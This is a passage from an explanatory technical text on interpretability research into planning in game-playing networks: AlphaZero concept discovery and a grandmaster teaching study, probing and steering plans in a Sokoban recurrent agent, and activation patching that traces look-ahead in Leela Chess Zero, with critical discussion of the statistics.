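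Rank is a poor way to count concepts. The activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0.001) have a rank of 2, because the 0.001 adds a full extra direction unless the researcher sets a threshold for ignoring it. One concept can also raise the rank by several, for example if the network encodes a knight manoeuvre with different activations in each part of the board. And two sets of games with equal ranks could have no directions in common, so the ranks alone don't measure how much AlphaZero's games and human games overlap.

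Another explanation for the difference is that the network learned from its own games, so it may distinguish between positions typical of those games more finely than between positions from grandmaster games. Grandmaster games might then span fewer directions even if the players had ideas that the network never learned.

To judge individual concepts, Schut and colleagues used a *novelty score*. They applied singular value decomposition to the activations from each collection of games. This produces a list of perpendicular directions, starting with those along which the activations are largest overall. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector v from the first k directions of each list:

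novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The directions uᵢʰ come from human games and uᵢᵃ from AlphaZero's. The weights β and γ are chosen to minimize each error. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions reconstruct the concept more accurately than the human ones do. The researchers accepted a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Of every 1,000 original vectors, 24 would remain after the teachability filter and 17 or 18 after both filters.

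For example, suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), the first direction from human games is (1, 0), and the first from AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). With k = 1, the human direction can reproduce the 0.6 but not the 0.8, so its error is 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's direction leaves an error of 0.6² = 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. With k = 2, both sets of directions reproduce v exactly and the score is 0. A concept can therefore look novel at a small k even when human games contain everything needed to express it, if human games vary less in that direction. Trying several values of k reduces this problem, but solves it only if the largest k is high enough to include the weaker human directions.

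The score may also favour AlphaZero because the concept vectors come from positions in its games, so we would expect some of them to fit its activations better even if they represent ordinary human ideas. A useful baseline would be to extract familiar concepts from AlphaZero's games in the same way and count how many the filter accepts. If it accepts most of them, the pass rate of nearly three-quarters among the teachable concepts is weak evidence of novelty.

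Lomasov and colleagues found that human concepts became harder to detect in the later layers of a different chess network. This is compatible with late layers containing something new, but failing to find familiar concepts does not identify unfamiliar ones. Even a perfect novelty score would compare only the games played, so it would miss any idea that a grandmaster considered but rejected.

### The grandmaster study

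Whether people already knew a concept, and whether they can learn it, is easier to investigate with people. Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all of them current or former world champions. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous. The study had three phases:

1. Each grandmaster tried to solve a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts.
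2. They saw the same puzzles again, this time with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. They tried a new set of puzzles on the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They didn't tell the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept, and they didn't describe the concepts in words. Each grandmaster worked on different concepts, 13 in total across the group. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

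| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| Total, by arithmetic | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

The counts come from the article, which reports a gain of 6 percentage points for the fourth grandmaster. That gain would fit 7 correct answers out of 16, or 44%, which is the figure in the preprint. Either way, this grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before.

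All four grandmasters improved, which is encouraging, but if each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, this would happen by luck in one study out of 16. When Schut and colleagues analysed the results by concept, they found that scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the result statistically significant.

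That standard error is too small for the counts. The most even set of changes that fits them is a gain of two puzzles on five concepts, a gain of one on three, no change on three and a loss of one on two. This set gives a standard error of about 0.32, and any less even set gives a larger one. The average gain could still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so the result may well remain significant by the usual standard. But this calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent, though they come from only four people. The researchers say that the sample is too small for firm statistical conclusions, and their abstract calls the study "preliminary".

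The study's lack of a control group is a more serious limitation than its size. The grandmasters might have done better the second time because they were used to the format, or because AlphaZero's solutions had taught them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but argue that players at this level already search for unobvious ideas. It still seems a concern, because the grandmasters did not know which puzzles shared a concept, and the easiest lesson to take from a mixed set of solutions may have been that the natural move was usually wrong.

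To test whether the grandmasters' improvement was general, the researchers could show another group solutions to unrelated AlphaZero puzzles and then give them the same final test. They could also teach each grandmaster half of the concepts and test them on all of them. If scores rose equally on the concepts they had not studied, the improvement would be general. This would take more data. A study would need about 85 independent puzzles in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between scores of 25% and 45% at the usual 5% significance level.

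The two sets of puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. Random assignment prevents systematic bias, but with only four puzzles in each set, one set can still be easier by chance. If a concept has four easy puzzles and four hard ones, the second set will include at least three of the easy ones 24% of the time. Such differences should partly cancel out over 13 concepts, but they make the result for any one concept unreliable.

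Another difficulty is that the marking rule measures agreement with AlphaZero. The puzzles came from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and in some of these positions, two moves may have been about equally good. A grandmaster who chose the one AlphaZero didn't choose would have been marked wrong. We could check this by using a long search to estimate how much value each answer loses, and giving partial credit accordingly. If the grandmasters' answers were already nearly as good as AlphaZero's in the first phase, the study would mainly show that they learned to predict its preferences.

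### One concept in detail

Schut and colleagues describe one concept on which a grandmaster improved from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural square that helps it control the centre. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into chasing it away by moving a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, so the only difference is that Black's pawn has advanced one square.

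That difference decides whether a later sacrifice works. Four moves after the bishop first moves, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count. If the pawn is on h6, Black's king is exposed and White is better, but if the pawn is still on h7, White is lost.

In the second puzzle, White makes a quiet queen move to d2. In one continuation, White later sacrifices the b-file pawn, even though White's king is on that file. The grandmaster, who had missed this idea too, called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural".

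The researchers summarise the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term or preventive goals, often by improving the position of White's pieces. This could describe many good plans, and they concede that it is not obvious what the two examples have in common. They also graphed how the concept relates to human ones, and found a positive link with White having more space later and a negative link with White having space at the start. They explain the negative link by saying that space is easier to gain when a player has little of it. That is reasonable, but a positive link at the start would have been just as easy to explain, by saying that the plan needs space to work.

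*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether the grandmasters had lacked the concept. Strong players know the idea of provoking a weakness, and the post suggests that they might have missed the bishop move because they did not calculate as far as the queen sacrifice. They may also have seen several good ideas and misjudged which was best. If so, AlphaZero's solutions revealed a calculation they had missed, and the improvement on new puzzles might reflect more careful searching. The researchers could test this by showing players the critical continuation without its evaluation. Players who immediately accepted the line had probably just failed to find it, while those who still rejected it would have misjudged it.

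The improvement from 0 to 2 is also weak evidence that the grandmaster learned this particular concept. Across both phases, the four grandmasters solved 36% of the puzzles. A player who learned nothing and had a 36% chance of solving each puzzle would still improve by at least two puzzles out of four about 13% of the time. Among 13 concepts, we would expect one or two such gains by luck.

For the same reason, we should not conclude that the five concepts without an improvement were beyond human understanding. Schut and colleagues mention differences in difficulty and overthinking as other possible reasons. However, every concept in the study had already passed the student test, so these five show that success with a student network does not guarantee success with a person. This is not surprising, because the student was an earlier version of the same network and could be trained on the prototypes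 50 times, while a grandmaster saw four solutions per concept and had to work out the common idea.

### From a useful concept to the reason for a move

Teaching a concept to a student network or a grandmaster leaves AlphaZero's own computation unchanged, so these tests cannot show why AlphaZero chose the bishop move. To find out, the researchers would need to weaken the concept in AlphaZero's activations and see whether the program played the natural move instead. They would have to do this every time the search called the network, because the search uses the same network to evaluate thousands of later positions.

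The result would also depend on the layer. A vector from layer 19 can affect both the policy and the values, while one from layer 23, which belongs to the policy part, can affect only which moves the search tries first, and a long enough search may correct for that. If weakening the vector at layer 19 made AlphaZero play the bishop to e3 at once, and weakening other discovered concepts by a comparable amount left its choice unchanged, this would be good evidence that the concept contributed to the decision.

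A researcher could also use the position to test whether the vector tracks the plan, by making two copies of the later position that differ only in whether Black's pawn is on h6 or h7. If the concept involves the exposed king that makes the sacrifice work, the copy with the pawn on h6 should score higher. Schut and colleagues could not share AlphaZero's code or the games they used, which are proprietary, but they published the study's puzzles. Other researchers could therefore start with Leela Chess Zero, but they would have to extract new vectors, because a direction in one network's activations has no meaning in another's.

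## Decoding and changing plans in a Sokoban agent without a search tree

Interventions are easier in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban than in chess. The board is small, the rules are simple, and the agent that researchers have studied most runs no search, so any plan it has must be in its activations.

In the standard version, the agent moves around an 8×8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. It pushes a box by stepping into it and wins when every box is on a target. It can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner without a target is stuck there.

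### A network with extra time to compute

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent, called DRC for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network component that carries numbers from one step to the next and learns which to keep. In a ConvLSTM, the numbers form a grid that matches the board. A layer updates the numbers at each square using the numbers there and at the eight surrounding squares.

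The version that later researchers analysed, DRC(3,3), has three of these layers, with 32 numbers per square in each. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times, making nine layers of computation per move. Each run is called a *tick*. The grid carries over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished computation. Every square also receives a summary of the whole board at each tick, which lets some information travel more than one square at a time.

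The network has no explicit world model and learns from rewards alone: 10 points for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for each step. Guez and colleagues compared it with other networks on randomly generated levels outside the training set.

| Network | Designed to imitate planning? | Levels solved after a billion training steps |
|---|---|---|
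| DRC(3,3) | No | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep network without memory) | No | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | No | 92% |
| I2A | Yes | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid | No | 74% |
| ATreeC | Yes | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Yes | 56% |

DRC(3,3) also solved only 3.5% fewer levels with seven boxes than with four. Memorising levels cannot explain these results, but the ResNet's score is a reason for caution, because it was close to the DRC's even though the ResNet has no memory for developing a plan across moves.

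The researchers then made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised the DRC agents' success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, while the LSTM without a grid did not improve. A smaller DRC, with its memory erased at every step, had failed to solve these medium levels in ten attempts, so the extra time helped on levels where an agent that only reacts to the current board tends to fail.

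Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. They asked whether, if a network imitates a planning algorithm almost perfectly, a definition should exclude it because of how it works inside. That is a fair question about what "planning" means, but to explain a move we still need to examine the network's activations.

### Two concepts for every square

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3), which solves 97.3% of new levels. They reasoned that an agent planning in Sokoban would probably keep track of individual squares, because what happens to a square depends mostly on its neighbours. They proposed two concepts:

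- *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each concept has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose the agent will push a box from the first square of a row to a target on the fourth. The box push direction is "right" for the first three squares and "never" for the fourth. After the first push, the first square's label changes to "never", unless the agent will later push another box across it.

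Both are unusually direct dynamic concepts. Their labels depend on what this particular agent will do, so a researcher cannot label a position just by looking at it. Bush and colleagues therefore let the agent finish each level and then labelled the earlier positions. They had to guess in advance which concepts the agent might use, whereas Schut and colleagues extracted unnamed concepts from AlphaZero's lines.

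Their main probes read only the 32 activations at one square. With one weight per activation for each of the five labels, a probe has 32 × 5 = 160 weights, and it uses the same weights at all 64 squares. The label with the highest score is the probe's answer. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. Averaging the F1 scores they report for the five labels gives the following macro F1 scores:

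| Concept and size of probe | Raw input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent direction, one square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent direction, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box direction, one square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box direction, 3×3 squares | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Including the neighbouring squares in the probe's input roughly doubles the baseline's score but adds much less to the score on the activations. The network therefore seems to store most of the information about a square's future at that square. This helps with explanation, because a person can draw the probe's predictions on the board as arrows.

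Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of its next ten actions. They trained linear probes to predict these actions from the activations for the entire board, which required 10,240 weights. The probes did only slightly better than the same kind of probes given the raw input, so the network does not appear to keep such a list, at least not in linear form.

If the plan is a map of arrows and not a list, it can show routes for two boxes but not which box the agent will move first. The order can matter, because one box may block the other's route. Each square also has only one arrow per concept, so if two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the map shows only the first crossing. The agent may represent the order in some other way, but these probes cannot show it.

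### How the decoded plan develops

The arrows Bush and colleagues drew usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The arrows for the boxes contained fewer mistakes than those for the agent's own movements, where most mistakes concerned how the agent would move when it was not pushing a box. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first finds routes for the boxes and then adds the walking in between.

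They drew the arrows after successive ticks and saw paths grow. Some paths extended from a box towards a target, while others extended backwards from a target until they met a path from a box. Several paths could grow in the same tick. This resembles *bidirectional search*, in which a program searches forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. Monte Carlo tree search only works forward from the current position.

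Some paths also changed in ways that suggest the network evaluates its plans. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. That route is impossible because the box would block the corridor and the agent could not reach the side it needs to push from. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that works. In another level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target. After a few ticks, the network redirected one, leaving the target for the box that could not reach any other.

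The researchers also changed the board after the agent had started. When they added a wall across the planned route, the arrows switched to another route in all five published examples, as they should if the network is planning. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in only three of five examples. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops improving them. The network also drew routes between boxes and targets on boards from which the researchers had removed the agent.

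Bush and colleagues call this evidence qualitative. It consists of selected examples from levels they designed to make plans easy to see, and they don't report how often the network rejects or fails to reject an impossible route. They also use words like "realise" when a path changes, which go beyond what the drawings show. A path might disappear because the network predicted that it would fail, or because another path became stronger.

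They have better evidence that the plans take time to develop. In 1,000 levels, they made the agent stand still for five steps, which gives it 15 ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. The macro F1 score rose over those ticks. This score measures how well the arrows match the agent's later moves, but they treat it as a measure of the plan's quality. The score would also rise if the agent settled on a bad plan and then followed it. But this agent solves nearly all ordinary levels, so the plans it settles on must usually be good.

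A separate test varied how far ahead the agent had to look. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and another target right at the entrance. The agent starts beside a box that it can immediately push onto the entrance target, but doing so closes the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The researchers made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and counted how many steps of standing still the agent needed to solve at least half of them:

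| Corridor length | Steps of standing still |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

We would expect this regular increase if a path grows back from the far end and the agent avoids the mistake only once the path reaches the entrance. The drawings for the longest corridors show this. But a slowly spreading signal that means only "keep this entrance open" could produce the same pattern, so the timing alone does not establish that the network represents a route.

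### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on these arrows, Bush and colleagues changed them by adding a label's weights, w, to the activations at a square. As in the amplification test for AlphaZero, this always raises the label's score, here by w · w, but it also changes the scores of the other labels. Suppose a square has only two activations, (0, 1), and the weights are (2, 1) for "right" and (−2, 2) for "never". Adding the weights for "right" raises its score from 1 to 6 and lowers the score for "never" from 2 to 0, so the probe's output changes from "never" to "right".

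The researchers designed two types of level, each with a short route and a long one. In the first type, the agent has to walk to an area that contains all the boxes and targets. In the second, three boxes are already next to their targets, and the agent has to push the fourth box to its target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They made 25 levels of each type and used rotation and reflection to turn each level into eight, which gave 200 levels per type.

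The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, with the standard deviation over five sets of vectors.

| Layer | Agent route, probe vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
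| 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The probe vectors do much better overall, but the results for the random vectors vary widely. For the agent's route at layer 3, the five random results average 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, which is only possible if at least one set of random vectors succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. One explanation is that the agent has only two routes, so anything that disrupts the short one may send it down the long one. The layer 3 results for box routes are more convincing because random vectors hardly ever produced the long route.

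A follow-up experiment supports this reading. When Bush and colleagues added only the direction for the long route and left the short route alone, both kinds of intervention became less successful, but the drop was far larger for the agent's routes than for the boxes'. Much of the effect on the agent's route therefore came from marking squares as "never". Success also fell when they made the vectors too strong, probably because this pushed the activations outside their normal range.

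Their most informative test for planning uses another 200 levels, each with a corridor that the agent can block by mistake. Without intervention, the agent fails all of them. In one version of the intervention, the researchers added the vector for the agent stepping *into* the corridor at the corridor entrance, leaving the nearby box's square unchanged. At layer 2, this often made the agent push the box out of the way first and then solve the level. When the researchers changed a later step in the plan, the agent changed the moves leading up to it, which the wall-following robot described earlier could not do.

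Adding a vector for the box instead of the agent's entry worked no better than random vectors at layer 2, but at layer 3 it worked much better than the vector for the agent's entry. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans around layer 2, and that by layer 3 changing the agent's path can no longer affect the box's route.

### Plans and thinking time during training

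If the agent relies on these plans to benefit from standing still, the plans and the benefit should appear at about the same time in training. Bush and colleagues saved the network every million training steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each version. Versions with more accurate probes tended to solve more additional levels when given five extra steps.

This correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve early in training and nearly any two of them will be correlated. The versions that gained most from standing still also showed the most improvement in their decoded plans during that time, and this more specific comparison adds a little support.

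The benefit of extra time changes during training. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained another DRC(3,3) and measured how many more levels it solved with eight extra steps. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. Perhaps the agent had learned to solve most medium levels without extra time, in which case the smaller benefit could be a sign of better planning.

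### The circuit behind the arrows

Neither the probes nor the interventions explain how the network finds a route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains this in detail for the network from 2024. Earlier work with probes found that this agent often pauses for a few steps before it acts, and that its plan changes faster during the pauses.

Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square. A *channel* is one of these numbers across all squares, so we can draw it as a map of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them, which they call *path channels*, hold parts of the plan. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. We can therefore read the plan from these channels without a probe. A path channel is the simplest kind of concept vector,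 with a weight of 1 for one activation and 0 for the rest.

| Type of channel | Number |
|---|---|
| Box paths | 20 |
| Agent paths | 10 |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 |
| Next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes and agent | 8 |
| No clear interpretation | 21 |

Some path channels are short-term and others long-term, so the network can represent two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. A short-term channel holds the first crossing, and a long-term channel holds the second until the first is over. The network therefore keeps at least some of the order of moves, which a single map of arrows leaves out.

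To see how the network builds a path, the researchers looked at its *kernels*, the small grids of weights through which one channel affects another. They describe the following process:

1. **Starting.** Kernels that respond to the input activate a few squares next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels copy the activation from each square to the next one along. Some continue the path in the same direction and others turn it. The straight ones have larger weights, so a path normally turns only when it cannot continue.
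3. **Stopping.** Walls and targets add negative values, which keep the path from running through them.
4. **Pruning.** The extending kernels also copy negative values, so a path that runs into a wall loses its last squares, then the ones before them.
5. **Choosing.** Where two short-term paths leave a square in different directions, each reduces the other's activation, and the stronger one soon suppresses the weaker.

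For example, suppose the last square before a wall has a value of 0.6 in the "box right" channel and the wall has −2. If a kernel adds half of each square's value to the square on its left, the last square falls to 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Its negative value then starts to reduce the value of the square to its left.

The network can use this to back out of a dead end. In one 20×20 level, a path grew backwards from the target and reached a fork. It went straight on, turned at a wall and hit a second one. Negative values spread back from the second wall towards the fork, until the other branch became active and met the path from the box. When the researchers changed the negative values at the second wall to positive ones, the path continued through the wall instead.

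The last part of the circuit turns the plan into a move. Other kernels copy the box's path into the agent's path, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. Another group of channels picks out the direction at the agent's square, and the network spreads that value over the whole board so its output layers can use it. After the move, the new position of the agent or box cancels the arrow it just followed.

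### Testing the circuit

Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels by eye, so they had to test the labels. They first erased what selected channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 others. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The remaining successes suggest that in many levels the network can rebuild a good enough plan at every step.

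They then changed activations at 10,000 moments in play to see whether the agent would take a different action of their choice:

| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent paths | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |
| Probe vectors for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe vectors for agent movement | 20.7% |

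The channels with the highest scores are the least informative about planning because they hold only the next action. According to the researchers, agent paths score lower because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and these paths matter only when it is not.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from the comparison that probes find a representation that predicts behaviour but does not cause it, since a probe also gives weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. This conclusion seems too strong, although reading single channels is simpler. The difference in scores is large for agent movement, but for box movement it is under four percentage points, with uncertainties of more than two on each score, so the probes had found much of what the network uses. The probes of Bush and colleagues also steered another DRC along entire routes.

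If strong extending kernels keep long paths active, strengthening them should help on boards that need longer paths than those seen in training. The network, trained only on 10×10 boards (including the outer walls), failed a 16×16 level with a long zigzag path. Multiplying the kernel weights by 1.2 let it solve this level and similar ones up to 25×25, and a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40×40 level. For these boards, the researchers replaced the output layers with a small probe because the original layers accept only one board size.

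Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 channels, and their labels only partly explain the others. When they predicted each channel's values from the current board and the agent's future moves, the correlation was 0.66 for box-path channels and 0.51 for agent-path channels. With features of the current board alone, it was below 0.2 for every channel. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks they trained independently.

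### Does this agent plan?

The agent clearly meets the first of Bush and colleagues' three conditions, that it forms plans. Probes and path channels both show sequences of future pushes and steps well beyond the next move. It also meets the third, that the plans influence its actions. The strongest evidence for this is the corridor test, where changing a later step altered the earlier ones.

The second condition is that the agent evaluates plans by predicting their consequences. The pruning mechanism concerns a particular path, and its result changes if that path runs into a wall, as a useful version of the condition should require. In that limited sense, the network tests whether a route is possible. But some consequences in Sokoban are harder to predict than hitting a wall. In the example with the impossible corridor, the agent could not reach the side of the box it had to push from. The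 published circuit explains how a path stops at a wall, but not how the network detects that kind of problem.

The network also does not seem to compare the quality of complete routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that path activations do not get weaker as a route gets longer, even though each step costs reward. The agent tends to take the shorter of two routes because paths grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one usually connects first and suppresses the other. They used this mechanism to make the agent take a longer route. The agent's preference for short routes is a side effect of timing, unlike AlphaZero's search, which prefers a line because it has estimated a better result for it.

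Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless compare the path activations to a value function, because positive values spread from targets and negative values from obstacles, and the network follows the stronger path. They also claim that the agent is a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal optimisation. Whether we accept this claim depends on what we require of an optimiser. The network searches for routes that connect boxes to targets and discards those that fail, but there is little evidence that it represents how good a whole plan's outcome is.

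It therefore seems right to say that the agent plans, though its planning is a specialised kind of route-finding. We can explain many of its moves in terms a person can follow. For example, it pushes a box left because this begins the only open route to a target. That explanation describes something the network computed, and we can check it by changing the route.

### Other agents

DRC(3,3) is an especially favourable case because its memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues repeated their experiments on several other agents in less detail.

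Two of the agents were DRCs of different shapes. One had a single layer that it ran nine times per move, and the other had nine layers that it ran once per move. Both represented the two concepts and could follow altered plans. In the nine-layer agent, probes for the box concept were slightly more accurate at layer 8, but interventions on box routes worked much better at layer 6, so choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone would have led to the wrong one.

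Bush and colleagues also trained a 24-block ResNet with no memory, so it must form any plan from scratch at every move. Accuracy peaked at about the tenth block for probes of box directions and at about the sixteenth for probes of the agent's directions. This fits the idea that the network plans first for the boxes and then for the agent. By the tenth block, the arrows formed a successful plan in two of the four levels shown. Interventions worked best at the first block, where the probes were less accurate. The researchers guess that the network makes a rough plan there and then refines it. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that this kind of planning doesn't require recurrent memory.

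The results for Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent eats food and avoids ghosts, are less clear. The original concept of approach direction did not work, so the researchers tried others until one did. That concept covered only the next 16 steps. Trying several concepts makes it more likely that one will succeed by chance or for an uninteresting reason. The researchers also could not tell whether the network stores directions or merely which squares the agent will visit, and they report no interventions for this game. The decoded paths often led to a power pill or an edible ghost, so the agent may plan towards such a target rather than a fixed number of steps ahead.

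In 2026, researchers began looking for similar plans in other types of agents. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) contains a checklist of findings about emergent planning that closely follows the Sokoban work. The list includes predictions that extend beyond the next action, plans that change when a route turns out to be impossible, and plans that grow from both boxes and targets. Some items could apply to almost any agent, but others, such as probes that read one location at a time, require a network laid out like the board.

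Language models have no such layout. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies one that must reach a goal on a grid, and trains a decoder to read the whole plan from a fixed set of activations, before and after the model reasons in text. The decoder predicts all the steps at once. A decoder that predicted them one by one could use its earlier answers to guess the next, for example by continuing in a straight line, and produce a plan that the model never represented. Even the all-at-once decoder could work out much of a simple route from the positions of the agent and the goal, so the choice of baseline matters a lot. The study measures how often the first N decoded steps are all correct, which is a stricter test of a complete plan than scoring each square separately.

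## Tracing look-ahead inside a chess network's single pass

The Sokoban agent represents its routes on the squares they cross, and it has several ticks to extend them before each move. In chess, the pieces move differently, an opponent replies, and the network runs only once per position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for representations of future moves in Leela Chess Zero with its tree search switched off. The policy network alone reaches ratings above 2600 on Lichess. Online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, as Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, but a network this strong still finds many moves that make sense only because of the moves that follow. It could find them by working out the follow-up, or by recognising the kind of position in which such moves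 tend to succeed.

### One token per square

The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer whose input tokens are the 64 squares of the board, rather than fragments of text as in a language model. The network has 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters, and each layer keeps 768 activations for every square. Within a layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares, and a feed-forward part then processes each square separately.

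The output layers score a move using only the final activations at its source square, which the piece leaves, and its target square, where the piece lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also keep information about *future* moves on the squares those moves involve.

Here, "move" means a single turn by one player, which chess players call a half-move or ply. The first move is the one Leela has to choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's follow-up.

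Like AlphaZero, Leela normally takes the current position and the seven before it as input. The researchers needed to alter positions freely, and inventing a plausible history for each altered board would have been difficult. They therefore fine-tuned the network to use only the current position, and it played as well as before.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning move and a known best line, and they used only lines of at least three moves. They then filtered the puzzles with a much smaller chess network, which has only 390,000 parameters, and kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

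- The small network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of the solver's moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply is easy to foresee.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The target square is g6 for the first two moves and h4 for the third.

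### Activation patching, one square at a time

For each puzzle, the researchers also needed a *corrupted* position, almost identical to the original but with a different best move. They generated candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original winning move fell below 10% while the small network's log odds for it fell by no more than 0.2. They also discarded changes that made the position much better for the solver, since the old move's probability might then fall only because an even better move had appeared. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least.

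The small network is a rough measure of what a player can notice at a glance. If a change to the position ruins the winning move but barely affects the small network's output, the change has probably spoiled something later in the line.

Activation patching then works as follows:

1. Run Leela on the original puzzle and note the probability of the winning move.
2. Run it on the corrupted position and save the activations.
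3. Run it on the original again, but at one layer replace the activations for one square with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how far the probability of the winning move has fallen.

Patching each of the 64 squares at each of the 15 layers takes 960 tests per puzzle. The researchers measured the fall in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average. A fall of that size multiplies the odds by e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.153, which would lower the winning move's probability from 50% to about 13%, or from 90% to about 58%.

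For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged only 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%. This is a demanding comparison because it uses the most influential of the 61 squares in each puzzle.

The important square also changes with depth. In the early layers it is the altered square, which is the only difference in the input. In the middle layers it is the third move's target, and in the last layers it is mainly the first move's target, because the output layers read the first move there. We would expect this order if the network uses the follow-up to judge the first move.

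The opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look any worse.

Patching activations from the corrupted run into the original shows that the network needed the information it lost, but not that the information on that one square is enough. Testing that would require copying activations from the original run into the corrupted one and checking whether the winning move returns. The size of the effect also depends on the corruptions. The filters favour changes that spoil the follow-up, such as a piece that newly guards h4, so the activations at h4 are among the most likely to differ. The test is still informative, because patching h4 would have had no effect on a network that ignored that square, but 1.88 is not an estimate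 of the effect in ordinary positions.

### Attention heads that link future moves to the present one

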